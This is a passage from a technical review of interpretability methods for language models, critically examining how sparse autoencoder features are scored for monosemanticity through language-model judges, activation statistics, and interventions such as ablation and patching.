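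That conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature that responds about equally to both meanings of "church" and both meanings of "dance" can't be used to tell which of the two words is present. When Ait Hou and Hwa looked for neurons that detect word form, they required a much stronger response to one word than to others, but they report no such test for this feature. The feature is dense, firing on nearly half of all inputs, and it may track part of speech, position or something else unrelated to particular words, in which case it would be sense-blind for a great many words.

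The average word had 2.7 sense-blind features at that layer of the SAE. Feature 5132 alone contributes 0.57 (232/407) to that average, or about a fifth. The published shares would be easier to interpret if they excluded dense features.

The neuron results have a related problem, because the selection method favours sense-blind neurons. To avoid relying on labelled meanings, Ait Hou and Hwa selected neurons as form detectors if they activated steadily across all sentences with a word and more strongly on that word than on others. Of these neurons, 67% were sense-blind and only 0.1% clearly separated the meanings. But the sentences covered both meanings, so a neuron that distinguished them would have activated less steadily and been less likely to be selected.

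When Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the expected effect of word form from a standard polysemanticity score, only about 10% of the neurons previously classed as polysemantic lost that label, averaged over the layers of GPT-2. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected for just the 50 strongest form detectors for each word.

### Effects on the model's predictions

Ait Hou and Hwa next tested whether neurons that separate meanings have a larger effect on the model's predictions. In GPT-2, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with their average values and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They did this for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group.

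| Neurons replaced | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons selective for meaning B had a clear and specific effect. The result for meaning A is much weaker, because replacing random neurons changed perplexity slightly more than replacing the selective ones did, and in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the selective neurons were 6.6 times as specific as the sense-blind ones, but that figure averages the two meanings and comes mostly from meaning B. In a separate test, replacing selective neurons lowered the model's accuracy in distinguishing meanings by 8 percentage points, from 73%, while replacing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point.

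The contrast was weaker in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, replacing selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as replacing the other groups. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

They also tried to remove the effect of word form. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation for its synonyms from the average for the word itself, then found the main directions in which these differences varied. Removing 20 such directions lowered *R* from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 made shared meaning the stronger influence. This suggests that much of the information about form lies in a small part of the space. However, the paper reports that removing the directions made same-word pairs more alike and synonyms less alike. That would have strengthened the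 influence of form, so the signs of those changes are probably wrong.

The practical gains were modest. On a standard test with 20 ambiguous words, classifiers using only the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons identified the right meaning 89.8% of the time, compared with 88.3% with all neurons and 83.6% with sense-blind ones. Ait Hou and Hwa also used ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of an MLP block, to try to change the model's prediction for one meaning of a word without affecting the other. Restricting the edit to selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. The increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but most of the unwanted effect on the other meaning remained.

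## Scores from language-model judges and activation statistics

Controlled tests require somebody to choose the words and meanings in advance, which is slow when an SAE has tens of thousands of features. So researchers often have a language model write a description of each feature, then test how well a model can predict the feature's activations from the description alone. Better predictions give the feature a higher auto-interpretation score. But an accurate description may list two unrelated meanings, so a high score doesn't show that a feature is monosemantic.

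### Predicting activations from a description

Cunningham and colleagues scored their features with a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had developed for neurons. It has four steps:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the feature's activation at every token and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Skip the feature if its activation varies within fewer than 20 fragments.
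2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the activation of each token, and ask it to describe when the feature fires.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation at every token of ten other fragments. Five of these activate the feature strongly, and five are random fragments in which its activation varies.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

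The score is therefore

*r* = Σₜ (*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*s*ₜ − *s̄*) / √[Σₜ (*a*ₜ − *ā*)² · Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *s̄*)²]

where *a*ₜ is the actual activation at token *t*, *s*ₜ is the predicted one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages over the 640 tokens. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0.

The first five features in one of their layer 1 dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the highest-scoring feature as firing on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns. Of the five descriptions, only this one names plainly unrelated things. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a feature for five unrelated concepts can score as well as a feature for one if the description has room for all five. In their view, the score measures whether people can put a feature's concepts into words, not how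 many concepts it has.

A description can also leave out a meaning and still score well. Suppose a feature has activation 10 on 20 legal words, 10 or less on 20 fruit words, and 0 on the rest of the 640 tokens. The table gives the scores of two descriptions if the model predicts 10 for every word that fits the description and 0 for the rest.

| Activation on fruit words | Score of "legal words" | Score of "legal words and fruit" |
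|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

When the response to fruit is weak, the description that omits it scores higher than the one that mentions it. Even when the two responses are equally strong, the incomplete description scores 0.70, higher than any of the five real features above.

The choice of test fragments can completely hide a feature's second meaning, because half of the fragments are among those that activate the feature most, and these may contain only legal words. Random fragments would give a fairer test if there were enough of them, but most features rarely fire strongly in a few hundred random tokens. The scores were much lower when Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments.

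### Comparison with other directions

The scores are more informative for comparing methods. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 SAE features at each layer of a small Pythia model, along with equal numbers of residual-stream coordinates, random directions, principal components and directions from independent component analysis (ICA). ICA finds directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible.

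SAE features scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Stream coordinates did no better than random directions. With random fragments only, SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, again mostly in the early layers.

The decline may mean that SAEs work less well in late layers, but the scoring method could also be responsible. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many late features are easiest to explain by their effect on the next token, which GPT-4 was not shown. GPT-4 also sometimes missed patterns that depended on the token before or after the active one. A late feature may therefore get a poor description and a low score even if it has a single function.

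Dictionary size made little difference to the scores, even when the dictionary had fewer features than the stream has dimensions. The merging theory of Mencattini and colleagues predicts that small dictionaries combine concepts that often occur together. Either these small dictionaries merged few concepts, or the mergers did not affect the scores. The second explanation is plausible, because a feature that combines a language with its usual subject matter is easy to describe.

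Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether a simple statistic of the activations could replace the judge. A direction for one rare concept should have activations near zero on most tokens and very high on a few, which is a strong positive skew. The correlation between skew and the judge's score was only about 0.2.

### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI replaced it with two yes-or-no tasks. In detection, the judge reads a passage and decides from the description whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones the feature fires on.

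Only fuzzing tests which word the feature fires on. Suppose a feature fires on "orange" in "The judge peeled an orange", but its description is "words about courts". In detection, the language-model judge sees the word "judge" and correctly answers that the feature fires, which raises the wrong description's score. In fuzzing, the model would reject a mark on "orange" and accept one on "judge". Both answers are wrong, so the description's score falls.

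Zhang and Wang describe the fuzzing test as using seven passages from each of ten activation levels, with the marks in the right place in five of the seven. Because the passages cover the whole range of activations, a description based on only the strongest examples should score lower on the weaker ones. For five examples, the new tasks take 4.3 seconds, compared with 73.9 seconds for predicting every activation. Scores from the two approaches correlate at 0.61, so they often differ for individual features.

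A description that lists unrelated meanings can still score well on fuzzing. If the feature fires on both nouns and the description is "words about courts and fruit", the judge will answer correctly whichever noun is marked. Fuzzing also treats all activations above zero alike, so it can't show that one meaning produces much stronger activations than the other.

### Sensitivity

These tests mostly start from text that activates the feature and check whether the description covers it. Sensitivity is the reverse, whether new text that fits the description activates the feature. According to Zhang and Wang, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI drew a similar distinction in 2024 by measuring a description's recall and precision separately. Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the description covers. Precision is the share of tokens matching the description that activate the feature,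 so it measures sensitivity on existing text.

Gao and colleagues criticised the correlation score for depending too much on recall. Their example is a feature described as "stop" that fires on the word only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". If a corpus contains "stop" 1,000 times and the feature fires on 100 of them, the description has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.1. The correlation could still be close to 1, because "stop" will be in the strongly activating fragments and probably in few of the random ones.

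Low sensitivity can also reveal absorption. Testing the "starts with S" feature on new S-words, for example, could expose its gap at "short".

High sensitivity doesn't rule out a second meaning. If a feature fires on every legal word and every fruit word, the description "legal words" has perfect sensitivity, but its recall is lower because it doesn't cover the firings on fruit words. In the invented corpus used earlier, only 254 of a feature's 1,000 firings were on legal words, so this description would have a recall of about 0.25. A test of whether a feature has one meaning therefore needs both measures, and even a description that does well on both may be a list of separate meanings.

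### Features of random transformers

A control experiment shows how little a high average score can mean. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model:

- the model as it was before training;
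- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same replacement, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place.

In a fourth version, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so "orange" had a different starting vector at each occurrence. They expected this version to score at chance.

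Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features sampled from each SAE and performed the fuzzing task on them. Its score was the AUC, the probability that it rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random versions had similar scores at every layer tested, while the version with inconsistent embeddings stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer lead.

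One reason is that a random transformer still starts from the same vector whenever it receives the same token. Its random weights transform that vector but preserve some information about the token, so an SAE can learn a feature for "orange", and the judge can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues also give a more general argument. If a vector *x* is a sum of a few concept directions, *x* = *Dz* with most entries of *z* equal to zero, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which is still a sum of a few directions. In small experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity also seemed to make their inputs sparser.

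The trained and random models did differ in how widely their features' activation was spread across tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy −Σ *p*ₜ ln *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t* of the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on "orange" and 2.08 if it is divided equally among eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

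The experiment shows that a high average score does not establish that an SAE has found something the model learned. The scores can still be accurate for individual features, since a feature for "orange" in a random transformer really is easy to interpret. Heap and colleagues state explicitly that the result does not rule out SAEs finding more in trained models. The tests covered one family of models and used one judge.

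The result means that an SAE can raise its average score by learning more single-word features. A feature that fires on "bank" in every sense would do well at fuzzing, although under PS-Eval it would count as a failure to separate meanings. Entropy doesn't solve this problem, because a feature divided equally between "judge" and "orange" has an entropy of only 0.69, lower than that of a feature for a broad but coherent topic.

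### Dominance and the ranking test

An average score also gives every feature the same weight, although some contribute far more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance at a token as its share of the total activation there:

ρᵢ(*x*) = |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| / Σⱼ |*f*ⱼ(*x*)|

If three features are active at "judge" with activations of 3, 5 and 2, their dominances are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Averaging a feature's dominance over tokens gives its mean dominance. In the median SAE that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activation at a token. Dominance measures only the size of activations in the SAE, so a feature could have a large activation and little effect on what the model predicts. Zhang and Wang nevertheless describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation.

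Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) divides features into four equal groups by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. For each feature, Mistral-7B, a small open model, writes a description from the 20 passages with the strongest activations. The prompt includes the most active token in each passage but not the size of the activation, and it sets a limit of 15 words to discourage lists. The model then answers 20 questions. In each, it uses only the description to rank three new passages, taken from different activation levels, by how strongly they activate the feature. The score is the share of questions with all three passages in the right order. Random guessing would score about 17% on average, and a judge that always identified the weakest passage but guessed between the other two would score 50%.

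Zhang and Wang motivate the ranking with an imagined feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 640 tokens has a 6% chance of including either. If the sample includes neither, a description that mentions only Socrates looks perfect, because it correctly predicts that the feature won't fire. This is a fair objection to uniform random sampling, but detection and fuzzing already include passages in which the feature fires.

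DAME would probably not score this imagined feature. It scores only features that fire in at least 80 passages, and a typical run has 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each. The imagined feature would fire two or three times in those 25,600 tokens. DAME's results therefore describe features that fire often.

DAME can also miss a second meaning in a common feature. Its detailed procedure takes strong passages from the 20 ranked just below those used for the description, middle passages from the next 20, and weak passages from the bottom 20, although Zhang and Wang say the three levels cover the whole range of activations. In the invented corpus with 1,000 firings, the 20 strongest were all on legal words, as were 54 of the next 60. If each firing were in its own passage, the description would be "legal words", and nearly all of the strong and middle passages would fit it. Fruit would appear mainly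 among the weakest passages, where the description correctly predicts a low rank. The feature could therefore score well even though 445 of its firings were on fruit.

### How large the gap is

Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. About a third of these SAEs take the outputs of MLP or attention blocks as input instead of the residual stream. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, and the rest averaged 64.1%. This difference of 2.3 percentage points is statistically significant (*p* = 7 × 10⁻⁸) but small, equal to about half a question out of twenty. In roughly a third of the SAEs, the dominant features did no worse than the others.

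The table shows the result for the seven SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features.

| Design | Score of dominant features (%) | Difference from the rest (points) | Median number of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 | 49 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 | 50 |
| TopK | 59.2 | −5.1 | 100 |
| PAnneal | 67.1 | −3.2 | 292 |
| ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 | 354 |
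| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 | 1,383 |

Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suggest that this is because these SAEs had so many features active at once that none could be very dominant. This explanation fits the rest of the table, where the gap mostly shrinks as the number of active features rises. But when Zhang and Wang grouped all the SAEs by number of active features, at least half in every group still showed a gap, so this number can't be the whole explanation.

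The gap also varied between models, and was largest, at 6.3 points, in the SAEs for the residual stream of Pythia-160m. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on MLP outputs of GPT-2 and OPT-125M, the dominant features scored slightly higher than the others. In larger models, the dominant features scored lower in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Zhang and Wang present these figures as extending the finding to larger models, but the Qwen3 results are close to what chance would produce.

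The choice of language model strongly affected the size of the gap. Zhang and Wang tested every combination of Mistral-7B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as writer and judge on six SAEs, and the average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points. Dominant features scored lower in at least five of the six SAEs with every combination, but the 2.3-point average depends heavily on Mistral-7B.

### What the gap means

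Dominant features tend to fire more often, and frequent features might be harder to describe. To control for this, Zhang and Wang compared each dominant feature with another that fired about equally often, and the gap was still about 2 points. This comparison did not match the features by type, so dominant features might score lower because more of them follow position or grammar. Such features can have a single meaning that is hard to recognise from examples, like many of the dense features that Sun and colleagues studied.

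If the dominant features had several meanings that were easy to name, longer descriptions should have helped them in particular. Zhang and Wang raised the limit from 15 words to 30 and then 60 on 28 SAEs. The actual descriptions grew only from 23 words to 35 on average, because the model often ignored the shorter limits. Scores rose by about 3 points overall, but the gap hardly changed, from 4.5 points to 4.1 and then 4.8. A lack of space for listing meanings therefore doesn't seem to cause the gap.

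Some low scores may be due to incomplete descriptions. One dominant feature, described as firing on commas between items in a list, had a perfect score, while another, described as firing on XML tags and their attributes, scored zero. XML tags are not an obviously incoherent group, and the feature may respond to different tags at different strengths for a reason that the description omits. That would lower its score on a ranking test even if the feature had only one meaning.

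In two SAEs, DAME had found large gaps between dominant features and the rest, of 11.8 and 9.5 points. Zhang and Wang gave the same features a yes-or-no test with marked tokens. The gaps disappeared, and the dominant features did very slightly better than the rest. Zhang and Wang take this as evidence that older tests miss a real problem. It could equally mean that descriptions of dominant features identify the right tokens as well as other descriptions do, and are worse only at predicting how strongly the feature fires on each.

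DAME is better at detecting errors about how strongly a feature activates. For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang wrote one correct description and one that reversed the high and middle levels of activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. The method that predicts activations on a numerical scale did so for 67, and the yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. The yes-or-no methods were at a disadvantage because both descriptions named the same text as activating the feature. The test also had no features with two unrelated triggers, so it doesn't show that DAME would detect the Socrates and Los Angeles feature.

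The best evidence that the dominant features have more meanings comes from synthetic data with 128 known concepts. Zhang and Wang measured the correlation between each feature in 105 SAEs and every concept, then subtracted each feature's second-highest correlation from its highest. A feature that follows only one concept should have a large difference. In 71 of the SAEs, the difference was significantly smaller for dominant features. This test used no language model, so the result can't be an effect of the judge.

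Zhang and Wang also compared each feature with single concepts and with pairs of the form "A or B", the pattern of a feature with two triggers. They chose the best match on half of the data and measured the correlation on the other half.

| Features | Best single concept | Best "A or B" pair |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant quarter | 0.447 | 0.616 |
| The rest | 0.273 | 0.363 |

The dominant features followed pairs of concepts more closely than single concepts, which supports the claim that they mix concepts. But they also followed their best single concept more closely than the other features followed theirs, so by that measure they look more monosemantic.

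The third synthetic measure is based on how often a concept is present when a feature fires. If the concept is present in a share *r* of the feature's firings and a share *p* of all examples, the score is (*r* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). It is 1 for a feature that fires only when the concept is present and about 0 for one that fires regardless of the concept. Across 210 SAEs, dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09 and the rest between 0.10 and 0.11. The difference was consistent, but both groups were close to zero. If a concept were present in 5% of examples, a score of 0.1 would mean it was present in only 14.5% of the feature's firings. These SAEs all separated the concepts poorly, so the results may not generalize well to SAEs that separate them better.

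### Coherence without a judge

Another way to avoid errors by the judge is to use the SAE's own activations. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, assume that inputs which activate a monosemantic feature will usually share other active features. Images that activate a feature for bird wings, for example, should often activate features for beaks and feathers too.

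They count a feature as active on an input if its activation exceeds its average over the training data. For two inputs that both activate the feature being scored, they then compare the sets of all active features:

similarity = *shared* / (*shared* + α · *only in the first* + β · *only in the second*)

With α and β set to 1, the similarity between two inputs is the number of active features they share divided by the number active in at least one of them. The feature's score is the average similarity over at most 1,000 random pairs of inputs that activate it. If two inputs each have four active features, their similarity is 1/7 (about 0.14) when they share only the feature being scored and 3/5 (0.6) when they share three.

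Filus and Pokuciński tested the score on 54 SAEs for three models that process images, two of which also process text. They used photographs from Mini-ImageNet, a collection with 100 categories, and compared the score with an existing measure that uses an image model to judge how similar the activating images are. Some image models place all images close together, which inflates the existing measure. The average cosine between two images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the two measures mostly agreed, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

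They also tested whether the score predicts how well one can remove a concept. For each SAE, they trained a linear probe to recognise the 100 categories, zeroed the features with the most weight for one category, and measured how much the probe's accuracy on that category fell. When they removed one feature, accuracy fell more for SAEs with higher average coherence, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.84 depending on the model. The older measure had similar correlations, from 0.72 to 0.88. But the SAEs also differed in how many features they allowed to be active. With fewer active features, each one may carry more of the information about a category, so this difference could account for part of the correlation.

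A feature's second meaning can be hard to detect from the average similarity. Suppose pairs of inputs with the same trigger have a similarity of 0.6, and pairs with different triggers have 0.1. A feature that fires equally often on Socrates and Los Angeles then scores 0.35, the same as a broad feature whose pairs all have a similarity of 0.35. If 90% of the firings are on Socrates, the score is 0.51, only slightly below the 0.6 for a single trigger. The individual similarities would distinguish these cases, because only the features with two triggers would have one cluster near 0.6 and another near 0.1.

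Filus and Pokuciński did not test the score on language models, where single tokens would replace whole images. A feature for nouns has one meaning, but "judge" and "orange" may share few other features, so the noun feature could score as badly as one that mixes courts and fruit. Dense features would instead make unrelated words look similar. The score also depends on the SAE's other features. If some of them each fire on both courts and fruit, they will count as shared, and the mixed feature will look more coherent than it is.

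## Interventions: removing words and removing directions

The scores described so far use activations from unaltered text. They can show that a feature fires on two words, but not whether it does so for the same reason. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 at "judge" and 4 at "orange" in "In court, the judge peeled an orange". It may respond to each word separately. Attention may instead have copied information from "judge" into the vector at "orange", so that "judge" causes both activations. Or "In court" may cause both. All three explanations fit the activations, but they predict different results for edited versions of the sentence.

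| Edit | Separate causes | "Judge" causes both | "In court" causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "judge" with "man" | Only the first response falls | Both fall | Neither falls |
| Delete "In court" | Neither falls | Neither falls | Both fall |

Editing the text shows what makes a feature fire. To learn how the rest of the model uses the feature, researchers can change the feature while keeping the text fixed, then measure the effect on the model's predictions.

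### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest way to edit the text is to delete each earlier token in turn. For a feature with an activation of 5 at the tenth token, the researcher runs the model without the first token, then without only the second, and so on, and records how far the activation at the original tenth token falls each time.

The 2023 SAE for a small Pythia model also had a feature for surnames. Deleting the first name cut the activation at the surname by about half, so the surname alone could activate the feature, but less strongly. Another feature responded to posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. These posts begin with "Q:" in the training data, and deleting the "Q" greatly reduced the activation. The words on which such a feature activates may have nothing in common, because the activation depends on how the text begins.

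Deleting one word at a time misses a cause when either of two words is enough to activate the feature. In "The judge and the lawyer shared an orange", a feature might fire on "orange" because the text has already mentioned somebody from a court. Deleting either "judge" or "lawyer" leaves the other, so the activation doesn't change. Deleting both would reveal the dependence, but a text with 100 earlier tokens has 4,950 pairs to try. Deletion also fails for a feature that responds to the first word of a text, because deleting that word makes the next one first.

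Yun and colleagues used a method that partly avoids this problem. They masked several random positions at once, repeated this many times, and fitted a weighted sum to predict the activation from the unmasked tokens. A token's weight estimates its contribution. The table shows the results for two invented features that depend on two words, assuming the researcher masks each word half the time and doesn't penalize large weights in the fit.

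| Rule | Activation with both words | With one deleted | With both deleted | Weight of each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both words are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Random masking identifies both words in either case, but the weights don't show which of the two rules applies. Deleting one word at a time does, so the methods work best together. For a feature that responded to the opening of biographies, Yun and colleagues found high weights on names, birth dates, family relations and careers. Someone who looked only at the highlighted word would have missed most of these.

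### Editing a list of adjectives

Deleting a word shows that it matters, but not which of its properties matters. To find out, a researcher can replace the word with others that share some of its properties. Yun and colleagues did this for an entry in their BERT dictionary that seemed to respond to several adjectives in a row. The original text described an album as full of "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They changed the list and measured the entry's activation at layer 8.

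| Change | Activation | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 | The entry responds to these particular words |
| Negative adjectives, such as "annoying" | 8.2 | It responds only to praise |
| Three adjectives deleted | 7.8 | It needs a long list |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "smooth" | 6.2 | It responds only to the grammar |
| Three adjectives masked | 5.3 | It responds only to the commas and layout |

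The entry had an activation of 7.9 on a new sentence that called a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant", so it was not specific to the album sentence. Its activation was zero on an unrelated sentence about balloons.

Yun and colleagues concluded that the entry represents consecutive adjectives, but a narrower description seems to fit their numbers better. Substituting neutral adjectives kept the list at its full length but lowered the activation by 3.3, while deleting three adjectives lowered it by only 1.7. The emotional force of the words therefore seems to matter more than the length of the list. One of the neutral words was "rock", which is usually a noun, so the substitution may also have changed the grammar slightly.

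The masked and shortened lists keep the same two adjectives, "thrilling" and "silly", but the activation is 5.3 for the masked list and 7.8 for the shortened one. The masks seem to have reduced the response, perhaps because they made the text unusual. A drop after masking may therefore overstate how much the masked words contributed. Yun and colleagues also tried only one sentence for each change, so a difference as small as 9.5 versus 9.2 means little.

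These edits test which parts of the text a response needs. Inserting words into unrelated text tests whether those words are enough to produce the response. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies this test to features that seem to represent reasoning. It finds the words and short phrases that most strongly activate each feature in reasoning text, then inserts them into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature represents reasoning, a few inserted words should hardly activate it. The paper tries several ways of inserting the words and calls a feature context-dependent if the largest effect has Cohen's *d* below 0.2 or is not statistically significant. A lack of significance is weak evidence of context dependence, because a real effect can fail to reach significance in a small sample.

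One could insert "judge" and "orange" separately into shopping lists and weather reports. If the feature still fired on both words, the original sentence would not explain the response. The feature might instead be responding to a property the words share, such as being nouns, and testing that would require the controlled comparisons described earlier.

### Removing a feature

To find out how the model uses a feature, researchers can remove it from the residual stream and let the later layers run normally. The usual method, ablation, subtracts the feature's contribution (its activation multiplied by its decoder vector). Ait Hou and Hwa similarly replaced the activations of neurons that separate two meanings of a word.

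Cunningham and colleagues subtracted just enough of a feature's vector from the stream vector to stop the feature from firing. Each feature's vector has length 1 and is used for both encoding and decoding. If its dot product with the stream vector is 5 and the bias is −2, the activation is 3, so they subtract 3 times the feature's vector. The dot product is then 2, and adding the bias gives zero. Removing the stream vector's whole component along the feature's direction would mean subtracting 5 times the feature's vector. The remaining 2 may come from other concepts whose directions overlap with this one, so the smaller change is less likely to affect them.

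When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature, the main effect was a lower score for a following "s". This makes sense because "s" follows the apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's". The scores of about 12,000 tokens fell at least slightly, but they displayed only those that fell by more than 0.1.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, carried out ablations on a much larger scale. They studied single-word features, which they identified by finding decoder vectors much closer to one token's embedding than to any other. They removed each feature wherever it fired and measured the change in the model's score for that word as the next token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, removing single-word features lowered the score significantly more than removing other features with similar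 activations.

Most of these effects were small. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average score fell by 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. A fall of 0.26 reduces the odds of the word by about 23%. The early features had a larger effect on the layers that followed, which measuring the final score can miss. For a feature that fires on "orange", the test also measures only whether "orange" becomes less likely to come next. It does not measure whether the model makes less use of the "orange" already in the text.

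Removing a feature may have little effect because other features carry the same information. To study this, Cho and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the stream at the layer where they had removed the feature. They counted a feature as replaceable if the word's rank among possible next tokens stayed within twice its original value, or within a small minimum. For most of the Gemma SAEs, 62% to 71% of features were replaceable. For the SAEs of Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 96% to 98% were.

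Cho and colleagues attribute this difference to how the SAEs were trained. Two kinds of SAE did give different results on Gemma-3-1B, 91% and 68%. But they tested the Llama and DeepSeek models with only one kind of SAE, which they did not test on Gemma, so part of the difference may come from the models. In either case, a weak effect after removing one feature doesn't show that the model ignores the concept.

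### Tracing the causes of a feature

Ablation can also show which earlier features cause a later one to fire. Cunningham and colleagues used it to study a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70m that fired on words inside parentheses. When they multiplied the feature's vector by the unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring tokens were all forms of the closing parenthesis.

They found the parenthesis feature's largest activation, *M*, and sampled 20 contexts in which its activation was between *M*/2 and *M*. They then removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, reran the model, and ranked the features by how much their removal lowered the parenthesis feature's activation. They repeated this for the highest-ranked features, which gave a tree of causes back through the layers.

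Cunningham and colleagues expect the earlier features to detect the different situations that precede a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and phrases. The parenthesis feature might therefore fire on both "1997" and "NATO". It would be predicting a closing parenthesis in both cases, but would look polysemantic in a list of highlighted words.

Sampling only the upper half of the range could miss causes that produce weaker activations. Removing one earlier feature at a time has the same weakness as deleting one word at a time. If either of two features is enough to activate the parenthesis feature, removing one of them may have no effect.

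### Patching chosen features

Removing a feature can put the stream into a state that no ordinary sentence would produce. Patching partly avoids this by replacing a feature's activations with those from another sentence. Cunningham and colleagues used it on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". In a second version of the sentence, "Vanessa" replaces "Bob", so the right answer becomes "Vanessa".

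They ran the model on the "Vanessa" sentence and saved the feature activations at every token. They then ran it on the "Bob" sentence and changed the stream vector at each position *i* to

*x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ∈F (*c̄*ᵢⱼ − *c*ᵢⱼ) *f*ⱼ

where *F* is the set of features they chose to patch, *f*ⱼ is the vector of feature *j*, *c*ᵢⱼ is its activation in the "Bob" sentence, and *c̄*ᵢⱼ is its activation in the "Vanessa" sentence. If the only differences at the second name are a "Bob" feature that goes from 3 to 0 and a "Vanessa" feature that goes from 0 to 4, the patch subtracts 3 times the "Bob" vector and adds 4 times the "Vanessa" vector.

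An automated search used 50 examples to rank the features by how much patching them helped. Cunningham and colleagues then measured the KL divergence between the patched predictions and those for the "Vanessa" sentence, which is zero when the two match exactly and rises as they differ. In layer 11 of Pythia-410m, SAE features reached a given divergence with fewer patches and smaller changes than principal components did. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

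The patched predictions did not match the target perfectly. Even when *F* contains every feature, the formula changes only the part of the vector that the SAE reconstructs, and the rest still comes from the "Bob" sentence. The sparsest dictionaries reconstructed the vectors less accurately, so they left a larger divergence.

Principal components are also a weak standard of comparison. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, set a higher one by building a dictionary from labelled sentences. They used the same task in GPT-2 small, but edited the activations of attention heads instead of the residual stream. They labelled each sentence with the name the model should predict, the repeated name, and the order of the two names. The vector for a label is the average activation over all sentences with that label,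 minus the average over all sentences. For example,

*u*(answer is Mary) = average of *a* when the answer is Mary − average of *a*

where *a* is the activation vector. To change the answer from Mary to Alex, they subtract the Mary vector and add the Alex vector.

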